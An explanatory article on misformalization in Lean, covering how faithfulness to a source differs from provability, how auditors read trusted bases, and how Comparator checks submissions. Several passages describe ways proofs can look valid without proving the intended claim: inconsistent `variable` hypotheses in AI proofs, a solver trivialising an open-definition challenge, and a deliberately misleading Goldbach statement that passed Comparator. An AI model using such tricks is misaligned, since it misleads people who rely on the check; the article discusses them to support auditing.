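# Detecting Misformalization: How to Tell Whether a Formal Statement Says What Its Source Means

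## What a proof checker certifies, and what it leaves open

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language strict enough for a machine to test every step against fixed rules of logic. Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar are well-known examples. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

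When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement being proved follows from Lean's axioms. Lean does not check whether that statement expresses the claim its author had in mind. The source statement is that claim in ordinary mathematical language. A formal statement is faithful to the source statement if it expresses the same claim. A misformalization is a formal statement that Lean accepts as well formed but that expresses a different claim.

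### Lean, its kernel and its library

People who use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, rarely write out proofs in full logical detail. Instead, they call tactics, small programs that search for the steps and fill them in. Each tactic must output a piece of proof in Lean's core language. A separate program, the kernel, checks the result and, according to the Lean manual, does nothing else. The kernel rejects invalid proofs, so a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted.

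The kernel can have bugs, and Lean's has had at least one. But it is small, and the handbook *Type Checking in Lean 4* encourages outside programmers to write their own versions. Several now exist, and a user in doubt can check a proof with all of them.

Almost everyone who formalizes mathematics builds on an existing library instead of starting from bare logic. Mathlib, Lean's main library, holds over two million lines of definitions and proved theorems that human reviewers have checked. Taylor says it covers most undergraduate and much graduate mathematics. An author who writes "prime" or "continuous" in Lean is nearly always using Mathlib's definition.

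### A statement and its proof

Lean treats a statement and its proof as separate expressions. Every expression in Lean has a type, roughly the kind of thing it is. The number 1 can have the type `ℕ`, the natural numbers, and a statement has the type `Prop`, short for proposition. A proof's type is the statement it proves, so Lean checks a proof by checking that it has the right type. The *Propositions and Proofs* chapter of Theorem Proving in Lean 4 explains this idea, known as propositions as types.

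A Lean theorem has a fixed layout: the word `theorem`, a name, the variables and hypotheses in parentheses, a colon, the conclusion, and the sign `:=`. The statement ends at `:=`, and the proof follows. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, illustrate the layout with the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means of two numbers. The variables are real numbers `a` and `b`, the hypotheses are `0 ≤ a` and `0 ≤ b`, and the conclusion is that the square root of `a * b` is at most `(a + b) / 2`. They write the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof, and Lean accepts the file with a warning.

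A statement can also be written as a definition, with no proof attached. Mathlib states Fermat's Last Theorem this way, and its documentation refers readers to an outside project for the proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, miswritten

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a short piece of Lean code that looks like this claim but is not. The left column below contains the full code, read from top to bottom.

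| Code | Reading |
|---|---|
| `import Mathlib` | Load the library. |
| `def FermatsLastTheorem` | Define a new object with this name. |
| `: Prop` | The object is a statement, something that can be true or false. |
| `:=` | What follows is its content. |
| `∀ a b c n : ℕ,` | For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, |
| `n ≥ 3 →` | if n is at least 3, then |
| `a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` | aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. |

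The code compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as grammatical and well typed. But the source statement is about positive integers, and Lean's natural numbers, `ℕ`, start at zero, as The Lean Language Reference specifies in *Natural Numbers*. The formal statement is false because a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 give 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Ruling out the case where all three numbers are zero would not fix it, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

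Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, and in their notation the same line would be correct. The error is a mismatch between that meaning of the symbol and Lean's definition, which includes 0. Lean gives no warning because the code is valid, but it would reject every attempted proof of the statement.

*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces a correct version, which adds the hypotheses `0 < a`, `0 < b` and `0 < c`. The third is redundant, because if a and b are positive then aⁿ + bⁿ is positive, so c cannot be zero. The versions with and without it make the same claim, and both are faithful. A source statement has no single correct translation to compare a candidate with letter by letter.

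### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A formal statement is well typed when Lean can parse it and every part has the type its position requires. The expression `a^n + b^n` cannot be a `Prop` because it denotes a number rather than a claim. Buzzard's miswritten statement is well typed, much as "seven is less than three" is a grammatical English sentence despite being false.

A formal statement is true when what it claims holds, with every symbol read according to Lean's definitions.

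A formal statement is provable from the library when it has a proof that uses only Lean's axioms and the library's definitions and theorems. If the axioms are sound, every provable statement is true, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some true statements have no proof from the axioms. More often, a proof exists in principle, but nobody has yet formalized the mathematics it needs. Fermat's Last Theorem, correctly stated, was in that position for decades after Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995. So if a prover, an AI system that searches for formal proofs, fails to find one, that is only weak evidence that the statement is false.

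Faithfulness is of another kind. The first three properties belong to the formal statement and the system around it. Faithfulness is a relation between the formal statement and a source statement outside that system, and no combination of the other three implies it. All the statements in this table compile:

| Formal statement | Source statement | True | Proved in Lean | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
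| Fermat's equation has no solution in `ℕ`, zero included, for n ≥ 3 | Fermat's Last Theorem | no | no | no |
| The same, with a, b and c positive | Fermat's Last Theorem | yes | yes, in 2026 | yes |
| The same, with a, b and c positive and n = 3 only | Fermat's Last Theorem | yes | yes | no |
| Every prime number is odd | "Every prime number is odd" | no | no | yes |

The last row covers sources that are themselves wrong. Suppose some lecture notes say "every prime number is odd" because the writer forgot about 2. A Lean statement that every prime is odd translates the sentence exactly, and it is false. Adding "except 2" would make it true, but the notes don't say that. Such sources occur in practice. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) collected 227 statements from four university textbooks and flagged 18 as either false as written or missing context lost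 in extraction.

The third row shows the opposite combination, a true and proved statement that is unfaithful. A team from a 2024 conference in Luminy formalized the proof for exponent 3, and the result appears as a lemma in *First Reductions Of The Problem*, a page from the written plan of a formalization. The statement is faithful as a lemma. If the same code were labeled "Fermat's Last Theorem", it would still compile with its proof, but it would not cover any exponent above 3.

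A false source statement can even become a proved theorem when it is formalized. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so `5 - 10 = 0` is a theorem, and Lean's *Natural numbers* gives it a one-word proof. The checker would accept that proof even if the author meant ordinary subtraction, where the answer is −5 and the equation is false.

Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. A misformalization that is false cannot be proved, and someone will eventually ask why the proof fails. But if it is true and easier than the source, it passes every check Lean performs, and the only sign of the error may be that the proof is shorter than expected.

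### Why the kernel cannot compare a statement with its source

For each theorem, the kernel computes the type of the proof expression and checks whether that type equals the declared statement under the core language's equality rules. Both are expressions in the same formal language. The kernel cannot check whether the statement is faithful to its source, because it would have to compare the statement with a sentence in a paper, or with an intention the author never wrote down, and it receives neither as input.

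*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala et al., 2025) defines formalization as transforming an expression in an informal language into a well-formed expression of a formal language that is equivalent to it under some criterion E. The formal language has a grammar and an exact semantics, but the informal language has vague boundaries, there is generally no algorithm for deciding what belongs to it, and its expressions can be ambiguous. E is therefore a condition on meaning and is hard even to specify. For practical use, the paper adds a validation criterion V, which approximates E and which a computer can evaluate. On this account, any automatic test of faithfulness is a V, and only experience can show how closely a given V tracks E.

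Lean can compare two formal statements, but if one of them is a formalization of the source, that formalization still has to be checked against the source. The same issue arose on a large scale in 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A comparison program confirmed that the statement Claude had proved matches Mathlib's statement of the theorem. This match is useful because experts have read Mathlib's statement and Buzzard considers the library trustworthy, but confidence that the statement expresses the theorem correctly still comes from those readers.

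*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, describes the strictest check it recommends, which tests whether a submitted solution proves exactly the statements in a trusted file. The check can also run the proofs through several independently written kernels. It still assumes that the trusted file contains no human error. Extra kernels reduce the risk of accepting a bad proof, but they can't detect a mistake in the statement being proved.

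### When a machine writes both the statement and the proof

For most of Lean's history, people wrote proofs by hand. Liehr and colleagues point out that this is slow because the author can't skip any details. Someone who spends weeks proving a statement has many chances to notice signs of misformalization, such as the statement being false or suspiciously easy to prove.

In autoformalization, a machine rather than a person translates ordinary mathematics into formal language. Taylor uses the word only when a language model writes the Lean code with little human input, and calls it "semi-autoformalization" when a person guides the definitions and statements. If a person writes the statement and a machine finds the proof, the kernel's acceptance is strong evidence of success, but if the machine also writes the statement, acceptance shows only that the machine proved what it wrote. Zhang and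 colleagues found statements that compiled but were unfaithful to their source in the output of all eight systems in their main comparison.

The volume of such work is also new. Claude wrote the Fermat proof largely autonomously in 11 days, and it is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Its final statement was short and famous, which made it easier for readers to check than the statements in a batch of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Buzzard reports in the Xena post that, of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that does not state the main theorem of the paper. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in its own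 right.

OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did. Checking the file with the kernel would not reveal the mistake, so the reader has to open the file and read the statement. Buzzard thinks this is typically easy for a Lean expert, but not always, because some statements rest on thousands of lines of new definitions that are not in Mathlib.

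## What must be read before a checked theorem can be trusted

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but a reader can learn what it proves from a handful of them. The rest of the code, including the lemmas and their proofs, matters only to whether the proof is valid, and the kernel checks that. The trusted base of a checked theorem is everything a person must trust without a machine proof before relying on the theorem. It has four parts: the kernel, the axioms the proof uses, the headline statement (the theorem the project set out to prove), and every definition the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions.

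In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagines giving someone computer files and claiming that they contain a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The recipient faces two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files contain a valid derivation in the stated logic, which a machine can check. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formula at the end means Fermat's Last Theorem. No machine can answer the second question, because it compares a formula with an informal statement. To answer it, the recipient needs to read only the assumptions, the formal statement and the definitions used "hereditarily" in stating it, which includes the definitions inside those definitions, and not the whole proof.

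A machine's answer to the first question is only as reliable as the checking program, so Pollack wants a checker small enough for a person to read and understand. Older systems did not always meet that standard. Pollack recalls J Moore's remark that, until someone used the prover NQTHM to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem, its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a doubter would have done better to read the proofs. The Lean kernel bug described in an August 2026 postmortem was a fault in the checker and did not affect whether any formal statement was faithful to its source.

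### A small example

Suppose a Lean file proves that there are infinitely many primes, using definitions its author wrote from scratch. The proof is Euclid's argument that N! + 1 has a prime divisor, which must be larger than N.

| Item in the file | Content | In the trusted base? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of `IsDivisor d n` | `∃ k, n = d * k` | yes, because `IsPrime` uses it |
| Definition of `IsPrime p` | `2 ≤ p ∧ ∀ d, IsDivisor d p → d = 1 ∨ d = p` | yes, because the headline statement uses it |
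| Definition of `prodUpTo n` | the product of the numbers from 1 to n | no |
| Lemma | every number from 2 up has a prime divisor | no |
| Headline statement | `∀ N, ∃ p, N < p ∧ IsPrime p` | yes |
| Proof of the headline statement | Euclid's argument | no |

If the author mistakenly leaves the last factor out of `prodUpTo`, Euclid's argument fails. For N = 5 it would give 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 + 1 = 25, whose only prime divisor, 5, is not larger than N. The kernel rejects the proof, and the author has to repair it. The theorem is still about primes, whichever proof the kernel finally accepts.

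A slip in `IsDivisor` is worse. Suppose the author types `∀ k` ("for every k") instead of `∃ k` ("there is a k"). Now d divides n only if n equals every multiple of d, including d × 0 = 0. No number from 2 up has any divisors under this definition, so all of them satisfy `IsPrime`. The headline statement now means only that there are arbitrarily large numbers, and the kernel accepts a trivial proof that takes p = N + 2. The text of the headline statement is unchanged, so a reader who checks only that line and the definition of `IsPrime` will miss the error.

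### Finding the statement and its axioms

By 2016, formalizations of the proofs of the four-color theorem, the odd order theorem and the Kepler conjecture were complete. According to Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, they had received little or no independent scrutiny. Adams proposed that an outside expert audit such projects without assuming that the team was competent or even honest. His test case was Flyspeck, the project led by Tom Hales to formalize the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 (about 74 percent) of space.

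Adams advises against searching the proof scripts for errors, and shows why by printing a fragment of Flyspeck code that he later reveals he has doctored. He changed an exponent from 2 to 4, which made a lemma false, but the proof assistant HOL Light still accepted it because a three-line function in another file could be used to forge theorems. Few people would notice this in scripts of 5,000 lines. Readers can trust a theorem without reading its lemmas only if the system that checks them is sound. Instead of searching the scripts, Adams exports the individual inferences and replays them in a separate, more trustworthy system. The doctored file would fail during export.

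The auditor then finds the headline statement and reads all of it, including the hypotheses. The final theorem of Flyspeck's main text was that the Kepler conjecture holds if three other results hold, including a classification of certain graphs and a long list of inequalities. The team had established those results separately, but anyone who read only the conclusion would have overestimated what this theorem proved.

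In Lean, hypotheses can also come from `variable` lines above the theorem. Rute (2025), writing on Lean's public chat forum, described inconsistent `variable` hypotheses as a simple way for an AI's proof to look believable when it isn't. Rute added that such exploits had been rare so far.

Next come the axioms. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists every axiom the proof relies on, including those used in lemmas many steps away. The Lean Language Reference describes how to read the result:

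| Name in the list | Meaning for the auditor |
|---|---|
| `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` | These are the standard axioms of Lean's logic. |
| `sorryAx` | The theorem or something it uses has an incomplete proof. |
| `Lean.trustCompiler` | The proof relies on the output of compiled code, so the compiler joins the trusted base. |
| Any other name | Someone has added an axiom, and the theorem is only as good as that axiom. |

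An added axiom can assert anything. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, stated the classification of finite simple groups in Lean using an axiom called `omitted`, which asserts that every proposition is true. The axiom let van Doorn skip the proofs of supporting facts, which is reasonable in a document meant only to state a theorem. In a file meant to prove a theorem, using the same axiom would make the proof worthless, and `#print axioms` would reveal the axiom.

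### Following the definitions

To collect the definitions, the auditor looks up every name in the headline statement, then every name in those definitions, and continues until the only names left belong to a library they already trust. Adams began this work for Flyspeck. The formal Kepler conjecture does not mention volume or density. It says that for every packing V there is a constant c such that, for every radius r of at least 1, the number of points of V within distance r of the origin is at most

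πr³/√18 + cr².

The points are the centers of spheres of radius 1. Adams explains why this matches the usual statement. Dividing both sides by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r on the right, and c/r approaches 0 as r grows. The left side becomes the number of spheres divided by r³. This equals their total volume divided by the volume of the large ball, because the factor 4π/3 cancels.

The statement uses `packing`, so the auditor looks that up too. A packing is defined as a set of points in which any two distinct points are at least 2 apart, which is right for spheres of radius 1. The auditor would next look up names such as `ball`, `dist` and `CARD` (the number of elements in a set), but Adams stopped at `packing` because he meant only to illustrate the method.

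Even this short reading involved some mathematics that no machine had checked. The formal statement counts each sphere whose center lies in the large ball, even if part of the sphere sticks out. Adams notes that this makes no difference in the limit but does not justify the claim. A thorough auditor would have to supply the justification.

The auditor reads text on a screen, while the proof assistant works with an internal expression. Pollack warned that a reader who doesn't understand how the two correspond can't believe anything the checker reports. Wiedijk (2012) named the problem after him in *Pollack-inconsistency*. According to Kubota's summary on a mailing list, a system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints.

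Adams gives an example where HOL Light displays the theorem `?x. !y. y = x`. This appears to say that some number x equals every number y, which is absurd. HOL Light has actually proved that some x equals a variable named `!y. y`. Adams reports that Wiedijk found misleading displays in Isabelle, Coq (now Rocq) and Mizar as well. Lean users face a related risk because the language lets authors add notation. The Lean manual warns that a malicious library could change how Lean interprets a theorem statement.

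### Comparing the proved statement with a separate one

Instead of deciphering someone else's statement, an auditor can write their own and have a program check that the two match. The Lean tool for this is Comparator, the program behind the strictest check in the Lean manual. According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the auditor and the person submitting the proof each supply a file:

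1. The auditor writes a challenge file, which contains the headline statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. Everything it imports must be trustworthy.
2. The other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof.
3. The auditor lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow, usually the three standard ones.
4. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage malicious code can do.
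5. It checks that every declaration used in the challenge's statement is the same in the solution.
6. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, then runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the auditor wishes, through a second kernel called nanoda.

Step 5 covers the definitions as well as the theorem statement. In the example about primes, a solution with `∀ k` in `IsDivisor` would fail against a challenge with `∃ k`, even though the theorem statements look identical. But if the auditor copied the faulty definition into the challenge file, Comparator would find a match. The auditor must also avoid compiling the solution beforehand, because its code could alter the challenge file.

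Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in. The documentation gives the example of a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver must define a proposition called `ChallengeSolution` and prove it equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a solver could define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof immediate and leaves the question unanswered. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a human, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

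The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built Comparator for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. In December 2025, Rute's *Does anyone use Comparator?* described it as a beta version at best. It has since become the only means of scoring in Lean Eval, a benchmark listed in Lean's package index, where a submission counts as correct only if Comparator accepts it. The benchmark's creators write each trusted statement once.

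### How the size of the base varies

A proof's length is a poor guide to how much someone has to read before trusting the theorem. The three cases below come from Buzzard's posts and from the projects themselves.

| Theorem | Size of the whole project | What the statement needs beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | nothing |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | about 5,600 lines of definitions |
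| Hodge conjecture | statement only, no proof | over 10,000 lines |

Fermat's Last Theorem is the easy case, because its statement uses natural numbers, addition, powers and order, all of which Mathlib defines. The proof needs far more advanced material. Xena's *FLT* (2026) mentions Fontaine theory and parts of Barry Mazur's work on the Eisenstein ideal. The definitions from that material don't appear in the statement, so a reader can ignore them.

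Asher used AI agents to compare some of the intermediate results with the papers they came from, and found that several were narrower than the originals or used different definitions. These differences matter to anyone who wants to reuse the results, but they do not weaken the final theorem. Confirming that the proof is valid was harder than reading the statement. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and he refused to claim anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

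Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) explains that every finite simple group is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group, a member of one of sixteen families "of Lie type", or one of 26 exceptions known as the sporadic groups. The Lean statement of this classification takes five lines, but each kind of group it lists needs a definition.

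The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, but Buzzard reports in Xena that only about 5,600 of them contain definitions the statement depends on. A reader checking the statement can skip the lemmas in the other lines, along with nearly all of the 2.05 million declarations that Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count in the whole project in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

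Someone still has to read those 5,600 lines. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib does not yet define, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the lines carefully. If a definition of "Lie type" admitted groups that don't belong there, it could make the theorem easier to prove without changing the five lines of the statement. Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

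The Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, shows that the base can be large even when there is no proof. Someone has proposed adding a Lean version to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of formal statements. Mathlib lacks several of the concepts it needs, including the cycle class map, so the proposal has to build them. Buzzard does not say how many of the proposal's 10,000 lines are definitions rather than supporting lemmas, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 5,600 for simple groups.

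Pollack argued that a formal theorem is no harder to understand than an ordinary one, since readers of a journal article also have to understand its main claim. That is plausible for Fermat's Last Theorem but less convincing for the classification of finite simple groups, where a specialist already knows what the sporadic groups are but still has to check that thousands of lines of new code describe them correctly. Pollack expected this difference to disappear only when mathematicians had accepted formal definitions for their basic notions and stated new work in terms of them. Mathlib provides such definitions for undergraduate mathematics, but not yet for the sporadic groups or the cycle class map.

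### When the headline statement is a different theorem

An auditor may find that a short, readable statement is not the advertised theorem, as happened with some of the papers in OpenAI's October release. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, describes how the accompanying Lean code invites readers to conclude that a result is true if the statement in the paper corresponds to the one in the code.

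That condition fails for about 38 theorems, 13 percent of those that came with code, because their code omits the paper's main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet done all the checks he recommends, though he had no reason to expect failures.

OpenAI's Lean file for the paper on Lech's conjecture covers only a corollary. The file is in a folder named `ComparatorChallenges`, and Comparator can confirm that a solution proves exactly what such a file states. Here, that would establish only the corollary. To test the paper's full claim, which has no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic, someone would have to write a new challenge file from the theorem in the paper.

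## The ways a formal statement can miss its source

Some formal statements differ from their source but still settle it, so their mismatches are less serious than the one in the Lean file on Lech's conjecture. The conclusions a reader can draw depend on which of the two claims implies the other.

### Weaker, stronger and unrelated statements

Let S be the intended claim and F the formal statement. F is weaker than S if S implies F but F does not imply S. F is stronger than S if F implies S but S does not imply F. If neither implies the other, they are unrelated, however similar they look. The examples in this table take Fermat's Last Theorem as S:

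| F compared with S | Example of F | A proof of F | A refutation of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| equivalent | the theorem with a redundant hypothesis | proves S | refutes S |
| weaker | exponent 3 only | leaves S open | refutes S |
| stronger | all exponents, zero allowed | proves S | leaves S open |
| unrelated | exponent 3 only, zero allowed | leaves S open | leaves S open |

In classical logic, any two true statements imply each other, so Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2 in a useless sense. So here, "F implies S" means that there is an argument from F to S that does not simply prove S from scratch.

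Most theorems have the form "if A, then G", and the effect of a change depends on whether it is to the hypothesis or the conclusion. In *Fyan*, a system for formalizing whole documents, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) state that a proof of the formal statement F carries over to the source S when F assumes no more than S and concludes no less. Leaving out H from "if A and H, then G" makes the statement stronger, because G must then hold in more cases, but leaving out H from "if A, then G and H" makes it weaker. When a translator drops both a hypothesis and part of the conclusion, the result is usually neither stronger nor weaker than the source.

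A missing goal makes a formal statement weaker and easier to prove, but a missing hypothesis makes it stronger, sometimes so strong that it is false. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five collections of Lean problems used to test provers, describes both omissions as making a statement weaker and easier to prove, which is wrong for missing hypotheses.

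### The extreme value theorem in three versions

The extreme value theorem is often stated as "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions, all of which compile. Each has a compact set `K` of real numbers and a real function `f` that is continuous on `K`.

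| Version | Is `K` assumed non-empty? | Conclusion | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | yes |
| B | no | `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | no |
| C | yes | `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | yes |

Version A is faithful. Its conclusion is that some single point x of K has a value at least as large as the value at every other point.

Version B is false when K is the empty set. The empty set is compact and every function on it is continuous, so the hypotheses hold, but the conclusion requires a point x in K, and there isn't one. B is stronger than the intended theorem, so this counterexample refutes only B. Yet B is a literal translation of the English sentence, which doesn't say that the set is non-empty, a condition mathematicians assume without noticing.

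Version C reverses the quantifiers, so x may now depend on y. Choosing x = y proves it, since f(y) ≤ f(y). This proof uses neither compactness nor continuity. The function f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, but it satisfies C's conclusion there. C is weaker than the theorem, and proving it does not show whether maxima exist.

Mohammad and Sheikh point out that a comparison in one direction misses half of these errors. B passes a test of whether F implies S, and C passes a test of whether S implies F, so both tests are needed to reject B and C.

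### Common causes

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) divides faithfulness into three requirements: every symbol denotes the intended concept, every formal statement means the same as its source sentence, and every claim in the source appears in the formal version. Reversed quantifiers violate the second.

A missing hypothesis can be harmless. In Exercise 3.8 of Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook, T is a linear map from a finite-dimensional space V to a space W. The task is to find a subspace U of V that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors T sends to zero) and satisfies range T = {Tu : u ∈ U}. The version in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate exercises, omits "finite-dimensional". The theorem holds without this hypothesis in Lean, whose standard axioms include the axiom of choice, though Ammanamanchi and colleagues write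 that the hypothesis is needed. By that axiom, the null space of T has a complement U even in infinite dimensions. Every vector v in V is then u + k, with u in U and k in the null space, so Tv = Tu. The formal statement is true and stronger than the exercise, so a proof of it solves the exercise.

The same kind of omission made an early Lean version of a 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad problem false. In the problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is colored red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1991 red points. The Lean version did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one red point.

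Translators also drop parts of a question. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

for the sides a, b and c of a triangle, and then asks when equality occurs. Several Lean versions in circulation contain only the inequality. They are weaker than the problem, and a prover that solves them has answered half of it. A corrected version adds that equality holds exactly when a = b = c.

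The wrong number domain can turn a statement around. A problem in the FormalMath collection defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. M is {2, 5, 10, 17, ...}, and N contains all of these and also 1, so M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version makes every quantity a natural number, and subtraction then stops at zero:

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
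|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5, ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| b² − 4b + 5, Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

N has lost both 1 and 2. The claimed inclusion is false in Lean, and the reverse inclusion is true.

A library may use a textbook's term for a different concept. One of Herstein's exercises is to prove that the ring of 2 × 2 real matrices has no ideals except zero and the whole ring. He means two-sided ideals, which are closed under multiplication by any matrix on either side. Zhao and colleagues note that for such rings Lean's `Ideal` means a left ideal, which need only be closed under multiplication on the left. Every two-sided ideal is also a left ideal, so the formal statement is stronger than the exercise. It is false, because the matrices whose second column is zero form a left ideal that is neither zero nor the whole ring.

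The last cause is a typing error that Lean accepts. When a theorem statement contains an undeclared name, Lean's `autoImplicit` setting, which is on by default, can add it as a new variable. Suppose an author means "if a < b, then a < b + 1" for real numbers but types `c + 1` instead of `b + 1`. Lean can treat the result as a claim about every real number c, which is false for a = 5, b = 6 and c = 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning the setting off so that Lean reports these errors.

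A missing pair of parentheses can also leave a variable outside the sum that defines it. Zhao and colleagues describe a competition problem in which the first five terms a + kd of an arithmetic series add up to 70 and the first ten add up to 210. Without parentheses around a + kd, Lean sums only a, and the k in kd becomes an unrelated variable. The equations become 5a + kd = 70 and 10a + kd = 210, which give a = 28 instead of the correct 8.4.

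### Lean's values for undefined expressions

A Lean function must return a value for every input of its type. Real division takes two real numbers, so `2 / 0` needs a value even though ordinary mathematics gives it none. Lean and Mathlib fill such gaps by convention:

| Expression | Ordinary mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| `2 - 3` in the natural numbers | −1, which is not a natural number | 0 |
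| `1 / 2` in the natural numbers | ½, which is not a natural number | 0 |
| `2 / 0` in the real numbers | undefined | 0 |
| square root of −1 in the real numbers | undefined | 0 |

The filler is not always 0. Mathlib's logarithm of a negative number, for example, is the logarithm of its absolute value.

These conventions do not make Lean inconsistent. Lean's division is a function that agrees with ordinary division wherever ordinary division is defined, and theorems about it include the necessary conditions. For instance, the rule that (a / b) · b = a has the hypothesis b ≠ 0. Defining division this way lets authors write a fraction without first proving that its denominator is nonzero.

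A formal statement can cover cases outside its source's intended scope. A textbook might state that (√x)² = x, and readers understand that x is not negative. If the Lean version lets x be any real number, it also covers x = −1. Lean defines √(−1) as 0, so the left side is 0 while the right side is −1. The formal statement is therefore stronger than the source, and false.

Natural-number division in Lean rounds down, which can make a formal statement false when its source is true. One problem asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a Lean version that uses natural numbers throughout. In that version, 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, so the smallest solution is 9 and the statement that it is 5 is false.

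Conventions can also make an open problem trivial. The Goldbach conjecture, in one form, is that every even number n from 6 up is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading Lean version. Instead of p + q = n, it asks for odd primes p and q with

p + q − n = 0.

The equations p + q = n and p + q − n = 0 are equivalent for integers, but for Lean's natural numbers the second means only that p + q is at most n, so p = q = 3 satisfies it for every n from 6 up. When n is 20, for example, Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0, although 3 + 3 is not 20.

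Karazoupis submitted the proof to an online version of Comparator, where it passed all six kernel checks. The proof adds no axioms and uses the standard definition of "prime". A separate check with exact integer arithmetic tested the pair (3, 3) against 999,998 even numbers, and the pair had the correct sum only for 6. The accepted statement is true but weaker than Goldbach's conjecture, and its proof is no evidence for the conjecture.

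### Where competent readers disagree

Zhao and colleagues re-examined 150 formal statements that experts had labeled consistent with their sources, using a stricter test under which a formal statement must restate the text, apart from conversions a reader sees at a glance. An AI model screened the statements, and the researchers confirmed each classification. Only 94 passed. Another 36 were equivalent to the text but needed an argument to show it, 12 relied on a reading or assumption the text does not state, and 8 were not equivalent. The 8 are plain errors, but the other 48 failures mostly reflect disagreement about what should count as faithful.

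Some disagreements arise when the formal statement is more general than its source. One competition problem specifies a = p/q, where p and q are positive integers with no common factor. The Lean version lets a be any rational number, including zero and negative numbers. The experts accepted it because a proof of the general statement covers the original. Zhao and colleagues' system flagged it for repair because the claim had changed. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models review Lean projects, also counts a strictly stronger statement as misaligned.

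Each position suits a different purpose. Someone who only wants to know whether the original theorem is true can accept a proof of a stronger one. Someone testing provers has reason to object, because the stronger version may be harder than the original, or false. The objection is also strong when the source is a student's work, because the student's step can be correct even if the stronger claim is false. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. When a step was vague, the system sometimes produced a stronger claim, which human evaluators judged inconsistent with what the student meant.

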